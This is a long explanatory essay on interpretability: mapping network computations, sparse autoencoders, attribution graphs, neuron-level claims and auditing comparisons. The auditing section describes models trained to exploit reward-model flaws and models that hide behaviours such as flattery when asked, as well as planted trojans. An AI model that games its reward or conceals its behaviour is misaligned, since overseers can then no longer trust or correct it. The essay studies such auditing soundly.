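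If a network takes one gradient step of fixed size, it should make large errors when the inputs are larger than those it was trained on. If it uses ridge regression, its errors should be largest when the examples contain little information. If it averages over rules from its training data, it should fail on any rule outside that set, however many examples the prompt contains. A test using only examples like those in the first column could not distinguish gradient descent from least squares.

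The best-fitting method depends on the network. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that trained transformers matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of regression tasks in training. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like a Bayesian average over those tasks, while those trained on enough tasks behaved like ridge regression, even on new tasks. The two matches are closely related, because ridge regression is itself a Bayesian average if the possible values of w follow a normal distribution centred on zero and the noise is also normal.

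Deqing Fu and colleagues (2023) argued that deeper transformers resemble a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its gradient. Near the solution, each step of gradient descent typically multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor, whereas each step of Newton's method, a second-order method, roughly squares it. An error of 0.5 falls to about 0.03 after four halvings but to about 0.00002 after four squarings. Fu and colleagues found that predictions improved from layer to layer at a rate much closer to Newton's method than to gradient descent. The transformers also coped with data on which gradient descent is very slow, so mapping them to gradient descent would have wrongly predicted a weakness. But the two accounts overlap, because von Oswald and colleagues had found that deeper networks transform the inputs between steps in a way that speeds up gradient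 descent.

None of this shows how a model trained on text learns from a prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the earlier experiments trained networks specifically for in-context learning, using weights and data unlike those of real language models. They compared prompting with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and found that the two methods changed the model's outputs differently and responded differently to the order of the examples. In the formula above, order makes no difference because rearranging the terms of a sum doesn't change the result.

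This is good evidence against a simple gradient-descent mapping for such models, though not against every version, because a method that takes one step per example depends on the order of the examples. For now, the match with gradient descent is well supported for small networks trained on regression, but using it to predict where a large language model will fail would be a mistake.

### Is there always a short description?

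Some networks may instead have no mapping that people could use, because even the shortest accurate description of what they do is too long to understand.

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether common neuroscience methods could explain a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, some proved necessary for only one of the games. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have called one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", although it served a general operation such as addition. Their other analyses also found patterns, but none that explained how the chip processes information.

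The chip has a short description, because engineers designed it from adders, registers and other standard parts. The study therefore suggests that ablation and similar methods can miss a description that exists, so a failure to map a network is weak evidence that no mapping is possible.

A trained network has no such designer, and Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* that it may not have a short description either. Fewer than 100 lines of code can train a network to recognise objects, but the trained network stores what it has learned about many kinds of objects in millions of weights. If that knowledge can't be compressed much, any accurate account of the network will be long. They concluded that people may understand such a network better through its training code than through its weights.

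This advice is of limited use for diagnosis. The training code may explain why a network tends to make certain kinds of errors, but it rarely shows which inputs will cause them. A long description also doesn't always rule out a mapping. A lookup table with a million entries is still a known operation, and it fails in a familiar way when an entry is missing or wrong. Finding those entries would take a lot of work, but it wouldn't require understanding a million different operations.

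In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers divide into separate parts. They tried to extract a smaller network for each class by removing neurons or channels without changing the remaining weights. The combined parts had to agree with the original network on at least 90 per cent of the inputs it was least certain about. Any two parts could share at most half of the units that either of them used, and each part had to be at least 30 per cent smaller than the original.

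| Network and task | Disagreement on uncertain inputs | Largest overlap | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 5% | 36% | Yes |
| BERT, 4 kinds of news story | 21% | 40% | No |

Two image networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, also failed. When the divided networks kept their original behaviour, their parts overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can be divided in this way and image networks can't, but BERT, a language transformer, failed on news stories, so the generalisation is weak.

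Even the success is less impressive than it looks. Each part kept half of the units. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of the units and together use three quarters, so they would overlap by about a third. An overlap of 36 per cent is therefore no sign that the parts specialise in their classes. BERT may have so many spare neurons that quite different halves of it can perform the task.

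Image networks may still have a short description despite these failures. A stage that detects curves helps to recognise cups, wheels and faces, so dividing the network by class would break up an operation that people understand. A program can be easy to explain even if all its functions rely on the same few subroutines. The experiment tested one way of dividing a network, and a mapping can divide it in quite different ways.

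### Ruling out mappings

The simplest reply to the theorem is to restrict the alignment. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned to pick the right name, the accuracy of linear alignments rose roughly in step with its performance, while the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear alignments but that they can't justify the choice formally. Linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may do part of the work. They can also miss values that a network really stores in a non-linear form. (Numbers on a circle or helix need not be a problem, because a linear search can exchange all the directions that the shape occupies.)

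Another safeguard is to test the alignment on inputs that differ from its training examples in a relevant way. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Tests on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed this weakness. It is also useful to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, which Heap and colleagues recommend as a routine check for sparse autoencoders. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of a learned operation.

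If several mappings survive, the most informative inputs are those on which they predict different answers. The sums 9 + 8 + 0 and 0 + 8 + 9 would distinguish the two accounts of the adding network if its layers had a limit of 15. Larger inputs would distinguish a fixed gradient step from least squares. Such tests also help diagnose the network, because they check for the failures that each mapping predicts.

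Sometimes there is no need to choose between mappings. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if all of them help people predict and control it. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Mappings can also describe a network at different levels of detail without contradicting each other, as with the Clock and the Pizza. However, a more abstract description may leave out the weakness that matters for diagnosis.

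## How much of a large model can be mapped?

In the XOR networks, researchers could check nearly every possible mapping, and they found too many that fit. A large language model can have over a million neurons in its MLP layers, and it is hard to find even one mapping that covers more than a fragment of what the model does. How much researchers can map depends partly on the units they use, such as neurons or features extracted from them.

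### Five concepts in two neurons

The usual argument against using neurons is that many of them are polysemantic, responding to things that seem unrelated. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. It therefore represents concepts as overlapping directions, each in the space of several neurons.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that hold five concepts. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, and stand for dog, apple, heart, river and chair, in that order. A later stage reads a concept by taking a weighted sum of the two activations, with that concept's direction as the weights:

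| Concepts present | Dog | Apple | Heart | River | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If only a dog is present, the network can remove the overlap by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves only "dog". But if a dog and a heart are both present, the same procedure leaves only "apple". Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely occur together, and a network that relies on it should have trouble with unusual combinations of familiar things.

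The example also shows why a single neuron can be hard to interpret. The neuron that measures horizontal position has a positive activation for dog, apple and chair, which have no obvious connection.

Sparse autoencoders try to recover the directions. They rewrite a list of activations, x, as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength f that can't be negative. Training makes

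|x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term measures what the features leave out, and the second penalises using many of them. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, lists such autoencoders for many open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

The information that features leave out can matter a great deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations at one layer with a reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time. The model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder as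 the loss falls. The estimate relies on extrapolated training curves, and newer autoencoders may do better. However, explaining a whole computation requires features at many layers, and each added layer can make the predictions worse.

A list of features can also leave out the operation a network performs. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Lee Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of networks that place the days of the week around a circle. Rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn changes each day into the next. Seven features, one for each day, could describe these activations well without showing that the network can find the next day by rotation.

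### Tracing one answer

A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations at one point in a network, so it shows what the network represents there but not how it computes the next layer's activations. A transcoder is a similar network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It does this with a small number of active features, so researchers can substitute it for the layer and trace the connections between features.

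In 2025, Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at one particular answer. This was the method behind the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. It works as follows:

1. Train transcoders to imitate all the MLP layers, and put them in place of those layers. The result is called a replacement model.
2. Run the original model on a prompt, and fix the replacement model's attention patterns at the values they had in the original.
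3. At every layer and position, add an error term, which is the difference between the real layer's output and the transcoder's.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later feature and the final logits. With the attention fixed, these influences are simple products of activations and weights.
5. Prune the graph by removing the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
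6. Group and label the remaining features, then change some of them in the original model to check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The error terms are needed because the replacement model is a poor copy of the original. For a research model with 18 layers, Anthropic's largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Suppose a real MLP layer adds 5 to the logit of "Austin" and the transcoder's features account for 4 of it. The error term supplies the remaining 1. The graph has an arrow from the error term to the answer but none into the error term, because nobody knows what it depends on.

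With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt, whether right or wrong. Its error agreement is therefore perfect by construction and is no evidence that the graph explains the wrong answer. Comparing how much of the support for a wrong answer comes from features and how much from error terms is more useful. If most of it comes from error terms, the graph shows where the explanation is incomplete but not what caused the wrong answer.

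Holding the attention patterns fixed hides another possible cause of errors. When GPT-2 small outputs the wrong name because its name mover heads attend to it, an attribution graph would show the heads copying the name but not how they came to attend to it, which is where the error occurred.

Step 6 provides the best evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model uses two lookups, from city to state and from state to capital. A known weakness of chained lookups is that an error in the first carries into the second. For instance, a model that wrongly places Reno in California should answer that the capital of Reno's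 state is Sacramento instead of Carson City.

Transcoders may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons. For the same kind of question about capitals, they found small groups of neurons that held the intermediate steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. They also report that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons have an advantage for diagnosis because they are part of the network, so they need no error terms to correct for an imperfect copy of it.

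Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried, and said that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is rough, since the people who developed the method also decided what was satisfying. It is also a share of the prompts tried, not of the model.

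### Why partial accuracy does not add up

Mapping a large model stage by stage is harder than the scores for individual stages suggest. Suppose a model computes an answer in ten stages, and researchers have matched each stage to an operation that gives the same result on 98 per cent of inputs. If the misses are independent, the share of inputs on which all ten stages match is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So on 18 per cent of inputs, at least one stage does something the mapping doesn't describe. With more stages the share that is fully matched falls quickly:

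| Each stage matches on | All of 10 stages | All of 50 stages | All of 100 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of inputs | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% of inputs | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% of inputs | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To match all ten stages on 98 per cent of inputs, each stage would have to match on about 99.8 per cent.

Independence means that a miss at one stage doesn't change the chance of a miss at another. Real misses probably overlap, because an unusual input can be hard to describe at several stages. The whole mapping would match on 98 per cent of inputs if all ten stages missed the same inputs, and on 80 per cent if no two stages missed the same input. Overlap raises the overall match rate but doesn't help much with diagnosis, because the unmatched inputs would then be the unusual ones, where the model is most likely to fail.

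An error in mapping one stage doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction about the answer. Two errors can cancel, or a later stage may only check whether a value is above some threshold and so ignore a small difference. Errors can also grow or shrink as they pass through the network. An error that grows by a fifth at every stage is about six times as large after ten stages, while one that shrinks by a fifth falls to about a tenth of its original size. In the small networks with compact proofs, most of the errors canceled, but nobody could give a short reason why they had to.

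Even a high total may not be enough to find a model's faults. A model that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs could make all its mistakes within the 18 per cent that the ten-stage mapping doesn't cover.

### The claim that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had worked on the curve detectors and on CLIP's neurons, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

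A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron of the simple kind described earlier can't have a negative activation, but many newer language models use neurons that compute two weighted sums, g and u, and multiply them after passing g through a smooth function:

activation = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) × u

If g = 4 and u = 2, the activation is about 7.9. If u is −2 instead, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron pushes later layers in the opposite direction. The two poles can therefore respond to different things and have different effects. The figure of 90 per cent is somewhat less impressive as a claim about whole neurons, because if the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons.

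Much of the essay is about InceptionV1, the source of some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata had seen the neuron that responds to cat heads and cars hundreds of times before he asked what the images had in common and concluded that it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. In another famous example, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination.

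He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. When he varied the network's size by a factor of 300, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as a single car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones. Superposition predicts more mixing when there is less room, so this is fairly strong evidence against it in that network, although it depends on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

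He attributes most of the remaining tangles to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and learns related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then learned "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells interpretability. Its research list includes a system for detecting personal data that it put into production with the Japanese company Rakuten. IBTimes UK reports that Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026.

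### How far the evidence goes

A broad enough description can fit almost any collection of things. The newsletter Hyperdimensional imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and suggests that what they have in common is being produced in Italy. Someone who thinks of this description after seeing the list has no evidence for it until it predicts something new.

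The companion paper, published in November, carried out such tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons (the experts). The researchers then gave the descriptions to another model:

- It predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with random text.
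- It simulated strong activations token by token. These simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be repaired.
- It wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture when neurons are strongly active. However, comparing against random text is a fairly easy test, because random passages usually have little to do with the description. Testing passages that almost fit the description would reveal more about its limits, which someone needs to know to predict mistakes.

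Tigges and colleagues also found that the model relies mostly on strong activations. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the experts for each token raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one role far more important than the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he found the work interesting but considered several of its examples polysemantic, and he did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

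The definition makes a large difference. OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, counted about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard or both. The newsletter thezvi, which is otherwise fairly positive about the essay, warns against comparing the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures directly.

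Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its strong activations seemed unrelated until he noticed that the neuron often detects that the word "boat" comes next. His tool had missed this because it examined only earlier words.

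*NeuronScope* (2026) gives a different impression, using a method designed to separate a neuron's meanings. The method breaks descriptions of the neuron's activations into small conditions and groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of it found an average of about five groups per neuron. Some neurons combined groups as different as causation and the use of prepositions. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the five groups could all stem from one main job, but a count of meanings is of little use unless every study groups meanings in the same way.

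Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found extra curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. Cammarata blames the network's architecture mainly for the confusion in its late layers, so this early-layer result is harder for him to explain.

### Does mapping get easier as it proceeds?

Cammarata compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle in which every piece limits where the others can go. If researchers know what the neurons before and after an unknown neuron do, they have fewer explanations to consider. He also believes larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than mapping only the parts people care about, such as those involved in deception.

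The first point is reasonable, since knowing that one neuron in InceptionV1 detects wheels makes it much easier to see why a later one responds to cars. But the constraint is only as reliable as the descriptions it starts from, and several loose descriptions can be consistent with each other even if none of them is accurate.

The advantage of size is less clear because an explanation of a single token also has to cover more neurons. In a study published under a pseudonym, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep for each token if the loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent, as in Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

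| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Cammarata's range for the neurons not understood in a different model has a midpoint of 3 per cent. If that percentage applied to the 286,000 neurons in the largest version of Gemma 3, a single token would still involve about 8,600 unexplained neurons.

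The study also questions Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8 per cent, but they also kept every neuron in another expert that is always active. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. inneratom-ai reduced this to 12 per cent for the same loss by ranking all the neurons together. Both percentages still support the finding that models rely on a minority of their neurons for each token. The study doesn't test whether the neurons are understandable.

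### What a label leaves out

Labelling every neuron correctly would still not map the network, because a label such as "responds to V shapes" doesn't describe how the neuron combines its inputs or how later stages use its output. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles, so labelling only the circles would not show which network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

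Cammarata makes a similar point in a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes. He says he used to think of neurons as nouns but now thinks a neuron is "less about what it sees than about what it does". Tigges and colleagues accordingly trace which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and they group its activations by these connections. This comes closer to a mapping than listing the texts that activate a neuron. Further steps would be to match the groups to known operations and to test whether the operations predict the model's errors.

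Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Labels for MLP neurons, however good, would not have directly shown what goes wrong in the attention heads when GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as already fairly tractable. He expects that attention will need a different tool, and so will the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers update.

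Nanda has also warned that knowing what some neurons do doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but neither would reveal the plan. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of neurons, from nearly 500,000 for a thousand neurons to about 500 billion for a million. Researchers don't have to check every pair, because the weights show which neurons feed the same later stage, but they have to study those connections as well as the labels.

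### Training networks to be legible

Another option is to train a network to be easier to map from the start. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every number in its input, so even a simple behaviour can involve many weights. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

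The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the required performance. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit used two neurons in the first layer and one attention head. One neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determined the closing mark. This mapping is close to complete because it covers both what the neurons respond to and how the network uses them.

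Researchers predicted a weakness in another circuit from the operation it performed, which labels alone would not have let them do. The model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. An attention head detected this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. That average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and their tests confirmed it.

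The researchers estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They could make the models more capable without making them harder to understand by increasing their size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. But they had not managed to keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the models that Goodfire studied have billions of weights.

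A legible model also doesn't explain an existing one, since the two may solve the same task differently. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the sparse model's activations and those of an ordinary model. They can then change a readable part of the sparse model, carry that change over to the ordinary one, and see whether it has the expected effect. The results were preliminary, and as with transcoders, any part of the ordinary model that the translation fails to capture remains unexplained.

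## Does mapping find failures that other methods miss?

Mappings have led researchers to several failures that nobody had reported before. For example, GPT-2 small often picks the wrong name when both names in the prompt occur twice, and a weight-sparse model makes mistakes when closing long lists. But people could also have found these weaknesses by trying unusual inputs, perhaps with much less work. Whether mapping is worth the effort depends on how it compares with these easier methods.

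### What a fair comparison needs

The organisers of a comparison have to know the fault to tell whether a team has found it or only come up with a plausible story. They can plant a fault by training a network to misbehave in a particular way, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. All the investigators should have the same time, computing power and training data. At least one team should work without mapping, since a success rate alone doesn't show what the mapping contributed.

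Unequal effort can distort the comparison between methods. Suppose a team with a mapping finds 90 per cent of the planted faults in 40 hours, while a team that only tries inputs finds 30 per cent in 4 hours. If each 4-hour session had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding each fault, ten sessions would find 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent. Real sessions would find fewer, because the faults missed in the first session are probably harder to find, but the gap between 90 and 30 per cent could still be largely due to the extra time.

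Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Researchers tend to plant faults that can be described in a sentence, whereas GPT-J's off-by-ten errors seem to follow from how the model represents every number.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), is an early comparison of this kind. They planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which here was a small patch, a texture applied to the whole picture, or an ordinary object such as a fork.

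The researchers first tried 16 heat-map methods on pictures that already contained a trigger. This favored the methods, since an investigator who had such pictures would already be close to finding the fault. The heat maps still often failed to highlight the trigger, and most methods did not consistently beat a simple edge detector.

They then tested seven methods that generate pictures from scratch to show what leads the network to a particular answer. People looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right one time in eight. Some methods helped considerably, but none was reliable for all the triggers.

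None of these tools is a mapping, so the study provides little evidence about mapping. Its lasting contributions are its design and its explanation of why interpretability tools had found so few unknown faults. Many of these tools analyse a network on an existing dataset, and if no picture in the dataset contains the trigger, the network does nothing unusual for them to analyse.

### Searching for a hidden objective

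Anthropic's researchers applied the same idea to a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained the model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use to train such models. They first trained it on invented documents describing these flaws, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. The finished model also exploited flaws that only the documents had covered, so it had apparently learned to seek high scores in general.

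Four teams looked for this hidden objective without knowing what it was. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of examining the inside of a model, because the three successful teams also had the training data, including the documents that described the flaws. Anyone who searched the data for suspicious topics had a good chance of finding them. The teams combined these searches with behavioural tests and sparse autoencoder features. Adding a team with the data but not the weights would have shown how much the features helped.

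A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a fair test. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. The same AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, so only the tools change.

Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only exchange text with the model, especially those that use another model to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so part of the difference may come from how well the agent used them. Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models trained on documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. The model in the 2025 game had learned about the flaws from documents, so that game may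 have been relatively easy.

### Features against simple probes

A simple probe is the obvious baseline for detecting a particular kind of problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with this baseline in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that were not in the training examples.

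An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. Probes that could use only a few sparse autoencoder features did worse:

- A probe with a single feature could not even fit the training examples.
- With about 20 features, a probe fitted them and also did well on new requests of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.
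- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests, so the limit on the number of features was not the only problem. The result suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their team had predicted the opposite. The team expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to be more robust, because it would have less chance to rely on accidental patterns. They also say they learned much more from such tasks than from measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, since nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful.

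The result is evidence against a component that many mappings use, but not direct evidence against mapping itself. A detector can use any signal that accompanies harmful requests, including new ones, even if the model doesn't use that signal, whereas explaining a failure requires a signal that affects the answer.

### Warnings from activations

Other detectors raise an alarm when a network is about to make a mistake. Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained one for a ResNet-50 that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 94 per cent accuracy. The monitor records activations at five places in the network, summarises their patterns with standard tools from signal processing, and learns which summaries go with wrong answers. The results below are AUCs, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than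 a right one:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 50.5% |
| Energy score (also based on the output) | 52.9% |
| ODIN (also based on the output) | 55.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance (how unusual the activations are) | 32.7% |
| Monitor, three training runs | 90.9%, 50.0%, 96.2% |

The monitor averages 79.0 per cent, but no single run came near that figure. Two worked well, and one did no better than guessing. The baselines are also suspiciously weak. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who established the highest output probability as a baseline in 2017, reported an AUC above 90 per cent for it on the same collection of photographs. The Mahalanobis score would be the best baseline, at 67.3 per cent, if we reversed it, though the direction would have to be chosen on separate data. The monitor's advantage may therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.

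Arunan's explanation of why the monitor works is weaker still. According to the paper, activations change more abruptly from layer to layer when the network is wrong. The average difference is only 1.9 per cent, and ranking answers by abruptness alone would place a wrong answer above a right one about 55 per cent of the time. When Arunan removed the part of the monitor designed to measure these changes, the monitor's AUC rose from 90.9 to 95.8 per cent in the run tested. Arunan warns against reading much into this rise because the versions trained for different lengths of time.

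Even a good monitor raises many false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of errors but flags 20 per cent of correct answers. A network with 94 per cent accuracy makes 60 errors in 1,000 pictures. The monitor catches 48 of them and flags 188 correct answers, so about one alarm in five is real. The monitor can still be useful if a person can check the flagged pictures quickly.

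Some monitors also help explain why they flag a case. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline tumours in scans. They counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the correct one. They trained sparse autoencoders on six layers, then trained a classifier to predict failure from the resulting features. Two radiologists agreed with the labels of all the features they saw, which included "tumor" and parts of the prostate. In tests on prostate, pancreatic and brain cancer, the monitor detected failures better than methods based on the network's output.

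In one example, the features for the surrounding anatomy were active whether the outline was right or wrong, but the tumour feature was strongly active only when the outline was right. This is more informative than a warning alone, because it suggests that the network failed to recognise the tumour rather than its surroundings. To find out why, researchers would next have to trace the inputs to the tumour feature.

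The alarm's accuracy may not come from the readable labels. Failures had fewer active features than successes, by more than 1.8 standard deviations. If both groups are roughly normally distributed, just counting active features would rank a failure below a success about 90 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues also report that some of the most predictive features have no meaning people can recognise.

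Their repair calculates a failure score for each small patch of the picture and deletes the patches with high scores from the outline. It can therefore remove healthy tissue that the network marked by mistake, but it can't add a tumour that the network missed.

### Clusters of wrong answers

An automated search can look for failures without access to a model's activations. In ProbeLLM, a system presented by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, one language model writes questions for another:

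1. The search starts from questions in an existing test.
2. It chooses between moving to a new topic and varying a question it has already tried.
3. The question writer can use web search and run code to establish the right answer.
4. If the model under test gets the question wrong, the search becomes more likely to continue from there.
5. At the end, the system groups similar failures and has a language model describe what each group has in common.

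Step 4 has to balance promising questions against neglected ones. The search gives each possible starting question a score,

e/n + β√(ln N / n),

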